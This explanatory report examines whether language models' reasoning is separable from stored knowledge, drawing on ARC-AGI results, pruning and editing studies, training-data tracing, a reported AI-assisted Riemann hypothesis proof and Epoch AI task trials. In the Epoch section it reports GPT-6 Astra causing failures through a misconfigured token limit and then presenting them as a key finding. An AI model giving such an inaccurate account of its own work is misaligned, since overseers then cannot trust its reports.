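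Perception may matter too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that it affects ARC-AGI-3 results more than planning does. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, citing one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with extra software that engineers had designed using other public games. The Foundation infers that the model could already read the grid and lacked only a strategy. That seems likely for this game, unless the software also helped the model read the grid. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the software.

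The clearest evidence about perception comes from the older puzzles. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to find out why GPT-4o solved only 19 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They made 600 simpler puzzles, each using one of six operations, and then described the same grids in sentences with coordinates instead of as rows of digits:

| Operation | Grid as digits | Grid in words |
|---|---|---|
| Change a shape's colour | 98% | 99% |
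| Fill a shape | 96% | 72% |
| Copy a shape | 15% | 40% |
| Move a shape | 13% | 53% |
| Mirror the grid | 12% | 30% |
| Scale the grid | 2% | 4% |

Describing the grid in words quadrupled the score for moving a shape, although the rule was the same. GPT-4o also did better at mirroring a grid to the right (28%) than to the left (13%). It writes each row from left to right, so for a leftward reflection it must write the reflected part before the original.

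Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely on pattern recognition similar to crystallized intelligence. Their best evidence comes from training Llama-3, a small model from Meta, on the six operations. Its score rose from 1% to 78% for scaling and from 2% to 27% for mirroring, but the share of full puzzles it solved fell from 5% to 2%. That drop could be chance, but practicing the operations didn't teach the model to combine them. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret as a lack of fluid ability, because a change of wording removed much of the problem. Both models are now outdated, and the leading models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

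### Practice on similar puzzles

High scores are also ambiguous. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training had prepared the leading models for the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. During a check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt included neither the code nor the name of the test.

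The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden puzzle is unlikely to be very different from all of them, so the model would be applying what this report calls learned procedures.

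Knowing the colour code doesn't show that this happened, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could pick up the code from a web page without solving any of them. Knowing the code does show that a model is familiar with the format, which could help it a little or a lot.

Very small models that only solve puzzles provide better evidence that practice raises scores. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, according to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles; the winning score the year before was 24.03%. A system built for one kind of puzzle can evidently do very well at it, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is not enough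 evidence of a general ability to reason.

Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 often have very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, though they should do about equally well on it if ARC-AGI-2 measures novel reasoning. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, has 81.7% and 2.6%. GPT-5.6 has 92.5% and 7.8%. Practice on grid puzzles would produce gaps like these, but so would differences in memory over a long game. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 scores also probably come from adapters and others from the standard set-up, which could contribute to the gaps.

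ARC-AGI-3 protects better against practice because its hidden games differ from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same format. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that had to run offline. The contest allowed it nine hours on a single graphics processor, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. Preparing a system for the format therefore seems to help even with games its designers haven't seen. Companies don't publish enough about their training to rule out such preparation for Astra or Fable.

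The Foundation claims more broadly that reasoning models do well only in fields where they already have a lot of knowledge and where a program can check the answers during training, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about models fits how developers train them, but the claim about humans is overstated, because people also reason much better about subjects they know. If the Foundation is even roughly right about models, their reasoning should not separate cleanly from their knowledge.

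### Search and what it costs

Chollet's definition emphasizes efficiency partly because a system with unlimited resources could solve any puzzle by trying everything. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) show how far a search can get with little computation. Their solver, AlexNot, contains no neural network and learns nothing from text. For each puzzle, it looks for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts from simple candidates, keeps the better ones, alters them and repeats. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the choice of changes. A person can read the resulting program.

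AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which cost over 5,000 times as much per puzzle. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, since those entries were tested on hidden puzzles. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

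A search that favours short programs can therefore solve some puzzles with no experience of similar ones. CompressARC, a small neural network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, such systems deserve some credit because they solve some puzzles with almost no practice. However, their designers supplied part of the ability by choosing the search's operations or the network's structure. Both systems score far below the leading language models.

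Trial and error inside the game can't explain the results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The model could still search for solutions in its reasoning, which the scoring rules don't penalize. But planning ahead requires knowing what each action does, and in a new game the only way to learn that is to act and interpret the result.

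The costs don't suggest that the model scored higher simply by using more computation either. In the standard set-up, a run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while one at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. More reasoning made the whole run cheaper, probably because the model needed fewer moves.

People were still much cheaper. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they finished. It included a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and at that minimum each success cost about $69. The cost per success was probably lower for most games, because many had six or more successful testers. The $342 is a commercial price that covers hardware and may include profit, so it is a poor comparison with ARC Prize's estimate that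 the electricity to run a brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

In 2025, running Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2 already cost only $2.20 per puzzle. Dollar prices fall quickly and are a weak measure of intelligence. Chollet's ratio is about knowledge and experience, so the number of actions taken in a new game is closer to what he meant.

### Did the model find the intended rule?

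A solver can get the right answer from the wrong rule. If the largest shape in every example is also the only red one, "keep the red shape" works as well as "keep the largest". Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested for this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept. They asked models, including o3, to state the rule as well as give the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but their stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. With images, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the rules with text and underestimate it with images.

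This evidence also has limits, because the rule a model states may not be the one it used. Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends methods that psychologists developed to study babies and animals. One warning from that research is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to unintended signals from the people around it.

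A wrong rule is less likely to go unnoticed in ARC-AGI-3, because later levels build on earlier ones and a mistaken rule soon leads to wasted moves. GPT-6 Astra's notes also show it using rules. In one game, it invented a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it would lengthen one coloured mechanism and then shorten another. In the standard set-up, the model depends on such notes for its later moves, so they are better evidence of the rules it used than an explanation written afterwards.

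The notes and the low number of actions are good evidence that Astra discovers rules it was never told. This is novel reasoning about the particular game, even if the model learned its general way of exploring games from practice. ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence, since its hidden puzzles resemble the public ones and systems with no wider ability do well on them.

It is less clear how far the ability extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive and welcomes its use of explicit symbolic models. But he says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and he expects it to work best where answers can be checked. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early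 2027, will instead test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

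## Can training or editing change knowledge and reasoning separately?

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is separate from its knowledge by changing the model and measuring the effect on each ability. If removing certain weights erases facts but leaves reasoning intact, recall must depend on something that reasoning doesn't require. This is a more direct test than GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games or a correlation between the two abilities, neither of which can settle the question because companies may improve both abilities at once.

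A single result of this kind has another possible explanation. Suppose both abilities depend on the same pool of weights, and recall fails once 30% of them are removed while reasoning lasts until 60%. Removing 40% would then hurt only recall, even though the two abilities share the same weights. This explanation fails if some other change hurts reasoning and spares recall, because with a single pool, recall would always fail first. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation, and they look for it in patients with different brain injuries. Hebb's patient, who kept his language but failed some nonverbal tests, provides only one of the two results needed.

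### Removing weights

Pruning shrinks a trained model by setting some of its weights to zero. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, used a method that tries to change each layer's output as little as possible. They then measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. These are averages for four models with 13 to 33 billion weights:

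| Task | Weights removed before the limit |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no passage supplied | 30% |
| Web search questions, no passage supplied | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage that contains the answer | 50% |
| Search questions with a passage that contains the answer | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives a made-up answer, which the model must repeat | 70% |
| Learning a rule for sorting numbers from examples (three kinds of rule) | 60–70% |

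In the last task, the prompt lists 32 sets of four whole numbers, each with a label, and the model has to label a new set. Stored facts don't help with this. On the task with made-up answers, stored facts interfere with using the passage. Pruning raised one model's accuracy on that task by 9.7%, perhaps because the weakened memory interfered less.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the sorting tasks survive only because they are easy by making one of them so hard that the models could barely learn it. Performance on it still withstood heavy pruning. However, the 5% limit is lenient here. Guessing gives 50% on a task with two labels, so a model that starts at 70% can drop to 66.5% and still pass, despite losing over a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

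The same pattern appears without pruning, in a family of separately trained models. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without a passage. With a passage, a model of 6.7 billion weights did almost as well as the largest. In both experiments, recall suffered more than the use of supplied text, so the two abilities could still depend on a single shared capacity, with recall failing first as it shrinks. The experiments also test only one part of reasoning, how well a model uses its prompt.

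### How many facts fit in a model?

Recall may fail first because every unrelated fact takes up room of its own, while one compact mechanism can learn many different rules from a prompt. Jin and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much room facts take. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details drawn at random from fixed lists. A random choice among *n* options contains log₂ *n* bits of information. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers, so one person's details contain:

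log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight, or one person's details, excluding the name, for roughly every 23 weights. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight.

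The models stored 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit per weight after 100. When useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model's size therefore limits what it can store, but a low recall score can also mean that the training data rarely stated the facts.

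### Adding storage or adding computation

Some designs add weights without adding much computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per weight than an ordinary model, although it used just 8.8% of its weights for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that reasoning benefits less from this design.

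Looping adds computation without adding weights by passing text through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared models of equal size that used either one pass or four. Both kinds stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, but the looped models did better at modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In *CHASE* (2026), which used a different type of network, running four layers six times instead of once raised accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems from 37% to 99%.

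These designs come closer to a double dissociation than pruning does, because adding experts mainly improves storage, while looping improves calculation and leaves storage unchanged. A single pool of weights would not explain both effects. However, the looping experiments used artificial tasks, and modular arithmetic requires a learned procedure more than novel reasoning, so they separate storing from computing, a narrower distinction than knowledge versus reasoning.

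### The best size for facts and for code

Developers face a similar choice when they decide how to spend a fixed amount of computation. The cost of training is roughly:

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

With the same amount of computation, a developer can train a model with 500 million weights on 2 billion tokens or one with 250 million weights on 4 billion. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best choice depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine levels of computation, and tested them on factual questions and on code. For the same computation, the best models for factual questions were larger and trained on fewer tokens than the best models for code.

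The training text could have caused this difference, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained new models on text with widely varying shares of each. A larger share of code raised the best model size for code, and a larger share of factual text raised it for factual questions. But when they compared the two skills at equal shares, facts still needed more weights. They attribute this to code being easier to compress, which fits the idea that unrelated facts must each be stored separately.

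They had the resources to run this check only at the lowest level of computation. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, and the tests measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct answer, not whether it could solve the problem. A model may assign high probability to a line of code because such lines are common. The result is good evidence that facts and code make different demands on a model, but weaker evidence about novel reasoning.

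### Editing out memorized text

All of these changes affect a whole model or its whole training. Editing only selected weights could show whether those weights matter for one ability and not the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights and public training data.

Their method depends on curvature, which describes how sharply a model's prediction errors increase when its weights change in a given direction. A memorized passage depends on a very exact setting of some weights, so for that passage the curvature is high. But each passage depends on different directions. In an average over many texts, those directions look nearly flat, while directions that many texts use keep a high curvature. Each table of weights *W* is a sum of components:

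*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

Here *v*ⱼ is a pattern in a layer's input, *u*ᵢ is a pattern in its output, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input pattern and λᵢ measures how much the errors depend on the output pattern. In three of the model's 32 layers, Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. These are some of the scores:

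| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recite memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Trivia, no passage supplied | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a passage | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Evaluating expressions such as "not True or False" | 76.4% | 81.2% |

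The model lost almost all of its ability to recite, became moderately worse at recalling facts, and could still solve the logic puzzles. Some of the other logic results mean little because the model scored close to chance to begin with. For example, it scored 54% at spotting invalid arguments, where guessing gives about 50%.

The edit reduced performance on arithmetic more than on trivia. In one school math problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. GSM8K is often used to test reasoning, but in this case the score fell because the model made calculation errors.

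Results from a rival method, BalancedSubnet, suggest that arithmetic is not simply the most fragile skill. BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off, cut recitation to 6%. It lowered the multistep arithmetic score only to 27.2%, but the score for recognizing the natural order of adjectives fell from 77.2% to 58.8%. The curvature edit lowered the adjective score only to 72.8% but did more damage to arithmetic, so the choice of which weights to remove affects which skills suffer.

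Merullo and colleagues can't say why arithmetic depends on the deleted components. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few texts require. Low average curvature indicates that weights are rarely important, not that they store facts. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived the edit, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%. The edit may therefore separate what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, and accuracy on facts and sums may fall because each individual fact or sum is rare. No comparable edit here has removed logic while sparing facts, so this result is again only half of a double dissociation.

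### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model answers factual questions from memory and mathematical questions by a method, the two kinds of answer should depend on different training documents. Retraining a model without each document in turn would show this but cost far too much. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect instead:

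influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

*L*(*x*) is the model's error on the document, and ∇*L*(*x*) gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. *H* is the curvature, which determines how far they move. *f* is the log probability of the model's answer, and ∇*f* converts the movement into a change in *f*. A document has high influence if counting it more heavily in training would make the answer more probable.

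They ranked 5 million documents for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, using two models from the company Cohere. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain, and one mathematical question was (7 − 4) × 7. They then looked for the answers among the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer found | Mathematical questions with the answer found |
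|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. A document showing how to find the slope of a line, in code or mathematical notation, ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while factual questions mostly did not share influential documents.

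For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in sampled documents with little influence. But the sample was only a small part of the training text, and they acknowledge that rare documents with the full answers might have ranked highly if the sample had included them. They also did not account for the later training on example answers.

These results are the clearest evidence that stored knowledge and learned procedures come from different training material. They don't show novel reasoning, since the models had seen the methods they used. Experiments that directly change the training data support the same conclusion. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning,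 although the sequences contain no facts about the world.

### Does training a model to reason improve its recall?

If practice on mathematics and code also helps reasoning models recall facts, the two abilities must share something. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, gave several of these models trivia questions without passages, along with the competition problems of MATH. They also tried switching off long reasoning by leaving the model's thinking section empty:

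| Model | Trivia, reasoning off | Trivia, reasoning on | MATH, reasoning off | MATH, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 65.5% | 64.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 71.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 25.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.8% | not tested | 90.4% |

Reasoning added about 14 points to the trivia scores of the two middle models, although a trivia question rarely requires deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two causes. Writing more tokens gives a model more computation, regardless of their content, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. For instance, a model that lists Australian cities may be more likely to come up with Canberra.

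Reasoning helps mostly with facts that are already in the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts a model has stored and only 5–15% of those it hasn't. The benefit is greater for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. A trivia score therefore reflects both what a model has stored and how well it can retrieve it, and only the first is knowledge in the strict sense.

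Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer, can improve this search even when a model doesn't reason at length. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers to one-step factual questions and told them not to explain. They removed every test question that relied on a fact from the training set. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions from real web searches rose from 21% to 34%, and the average relative gain across models and tests was about 27%. Accuracy did not rise meaningfully on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions.

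The models had not learned new facts. Before the training, they could usually find the same facts if given 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before the training. Training fixed about 52% of the questions that the model had been getting wrong when the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 of those samples, but only 6–13% when it never appeared. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that training on rare facts brought out common ones that a model had failed to produce.

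These experiments rewarded factual answers, so they don't show how training on mathematics affects recall. Comparing a model with reasoning switched on and off doesn't show this either, because its training is the same in both cases. Ma and Hewitt found that GPT-OSS-20B also improved on MATH after training on trivia, which hints at transfer from factual training to mathematics. On the present evidence, reasoning and access to knowledge overlap considerably, while the amount of stored knowledge depends more on the model's size and the text it was trained on.

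### From memorized examples to general circuits

A network can also memorize answers to a task first and learn a procedure for it later. Suppose a small network trains on half of all the sums possible on a clock face, such as 9 + 5 = 2. It may soon get every training sum right but nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it can suddenly start getting the others right too. Researchers call this grokking, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The network usually becomes simpler because a compact circuit, a group of weights that together carry out a calculation, replaces the memorized examples.

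Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Conceptual:** the model has one internal pattern for a thing, however the text describes it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- **State of the world:** the model connects such patterns into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
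- **Principled:** the model has a circuit that captures the rule behind many facts.

Facts about the world resemble crystallized knowledge, but the circuits are learned procedures, which fit neither of Cattell's categories well. Beckmann and Queloz add that models keep simple shortcuts and use them in parallel with their circuits. This may be why arithmetic is hard to classify. A model could recall some sums, estimate others and calculate the rest, in proportions that depend on its size and training.

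Storage and generalization also affect each other during training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work by John Morris and colleagues in which models memorized until their capacity was full, and only then began to grok, or learn rules that generalize. A model with less capacity might therefore learn general rules sooner. If so, limiting a model's knowledge could improve its reasoning, and the two abilities would be distinct but not independent.

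### A cognitive core without the encyclopedia

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, wants to build on this separation. In June 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), he described a model with a few billion weights that would always run on every personal computer. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition of this "cognitive core" as a model that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed something similar a few weeks earlier. In a podcast interview that October, quoted by Gawronsky in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, Karpathy suggested that in 20 years a model with even a billion weights might be able to hold a productive conversation. Such a model would recognize when it didn't know a fact and look it up.

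DeepSeek's small model in Ma and Hewitt's table already has this kind of profile. With 1.5 billion weights, it solved 65% of the MATH problems but answered only 13% of the trivia questions. GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning switched off solved 26% of the MATH problems and answered 45% of the trivia questions. Each model is far ahead on one test, so no single scale of ability can rank them. But MATH is an old public benchmark, and DeepSeek trained the small model on solutions written by a much larger one, so the small model's MATH score may mostly reflect learned procedures. That score also didn't fall when the model's thinking section was empty, probably because it wrote the steps in its answer instead.

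Goedecke raises two objections to the cognitive core. First, a model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, so removing the examples could remove the technique. This is plausible because many of the documents that Ruis and colleagues traced were worked examples. Second, good reasoning may need broad concepts that small models lack. Goedecke cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only the concept "dog" in a small model, but also "animal" and "pet" in a large one.

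Many problems also require several facts. If a problem requires three independent facts and a model recalls each with 90% probability, it will recall all three 73% of the time. At 75% per fact, that falls to 42%, even if the model's reasoning is perfect. A search tool could supply the missing facts, but the model would first have to identify which ones it lacked, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

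## What do solved open problems and failures on easy questions add?

Karpathy's cognitive core would look up any fact it lacked, but nobody can look up the answer to an open problem. A model that solves one can't have recalled the solution, because the solution wasn't in its training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Four days later, Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, whose easy questions even the best models did not answer reliably.

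### The problem and the missing tool

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have long had a good estimate of π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*:

π(*x*) ≈ ∫₂ˣ d*t* / log *t*

For *x* = 10¹², the estimate is about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion primes. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than √*x*. Bernhard Riemann originally stated it in 1859 as a claim about where a function called zeta equals zero.

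Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of it counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so if every solution is an *m*-fold zero:

number of solutions ≤ *d*/*m*

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a 20-fold zero, there can be at most 50 solutions. The bound is strong only if the multiplicity *m* is high, and mathematicians establish multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so Stepanov's argument did not carry over to the original problem.

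### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

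Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts to replace the missing multiplicity. A theta lift is an existing technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates multiplicity, but the chain has to be the right length. Claude suggested √*X* lifts for a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge says this step will astonish other mathematicians, though he adds that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else. He counts tens of such contributions.

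Alpöge was not an expert in this part of number theory and released the proof before he had mastered all of it, so much of the specialist knowledge must have come from Claude. This account of who contributed what relies on his own recollection, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But a mathematician has little reason to understate his part in proving the most famous conjecture in his field.

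The pair also built on very recent work. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result called the Stepanov determinant, and ends on 16 November.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had checked for four possible faults:

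- **The official statement could be wrong.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- **The code could fail to compile.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- **The code could prove something else.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
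- **Lean could accept a false step.** Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, went through an exported copy of the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check showed the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The argument therefore contains no hidden assumption.

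The proof is correct, but a computer check doesn't explain why it works or how Claude found each step. Rubinstein is using three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof for human readers. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. Meanwhile, the formal proof has become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

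### New reasoning from a large store of knowledge

The proof required novel reasoning, because Claude had stored neither the answer nor a ready-made method. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both available to everyone, but using a long chain of theta lifts to repair Stepanov's method was new. Alpöge and Claude share the credit, since Alpöge chose the direction, and the proof can't show what Claude would have done without him.

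An earlier result involved less guidance. In August 2026, Anthropic described a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude found after being asked to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed at that, but it extended published ideas, wrote up the findings and recommended that a number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude. So with only a bare request, Claude got a smaller result that stayed closer to earlier work. The comparison does not isolate the effect of human guidance, though, because the later case also followed three more months of progress on the models and OpenAI's October result.

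Neither case separates reasoning from knowledge. Alpöge calls the amount of mathematics in the proof astounding. A model that reasoned equally well but had never learned about theta lifts could not have suggested a chain of them. This supports Goedecke's doubts about a cognitive core, at least for research mathematics.

The proof also provides little evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense of efficient learning. The problem was extremely difficult, but Claude had trained on much of the mathematics published over several centuries. And a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, so it can't show how efficient the search was.

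Selection is another worry, because a company can try its models on hundreds of open problems and announce only the successes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that this objection is weaker here than for earlier results, because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem to watch.

### Research without an automatic check

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so a model can keep trying until a proof passes, but most intellectual work has no such test.

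Epoch AI has tried to measure models on work of this kind by giving them its own tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% would mean a model's work met every requirement Epoch sets for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement.

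In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra almost certainly knew what a token limit does, since this is elementary, and the inference from "no answer" to "cut off too early" is short. But it failed to consider that its own set-up might have caused the failures.

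Hong found the same kind of weakness in the newer models tested in the November round. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review itself would not have replaced an outside check. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The gap resembles the "Claudiness" component in Epoch's earlier analysis, which also favoured Claude on office work.

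Reusing existing ideas seems to show a lack of novel reasoning, which seems to conflict with the Riemann proof. The automatic check may explain the difference, because a model that gets no sign of failure has no reason to abandon its first idea. But Alpöge and Claude also had weeks to work and an expert to choose the direction. The two cases differ in all of these conditions, so comparing them can't show which one matters most. Epoch's test is also small, people grade it by hand, and it gets harder as models improve. For instance, the researchers dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

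### Easy questions asked sixteen times

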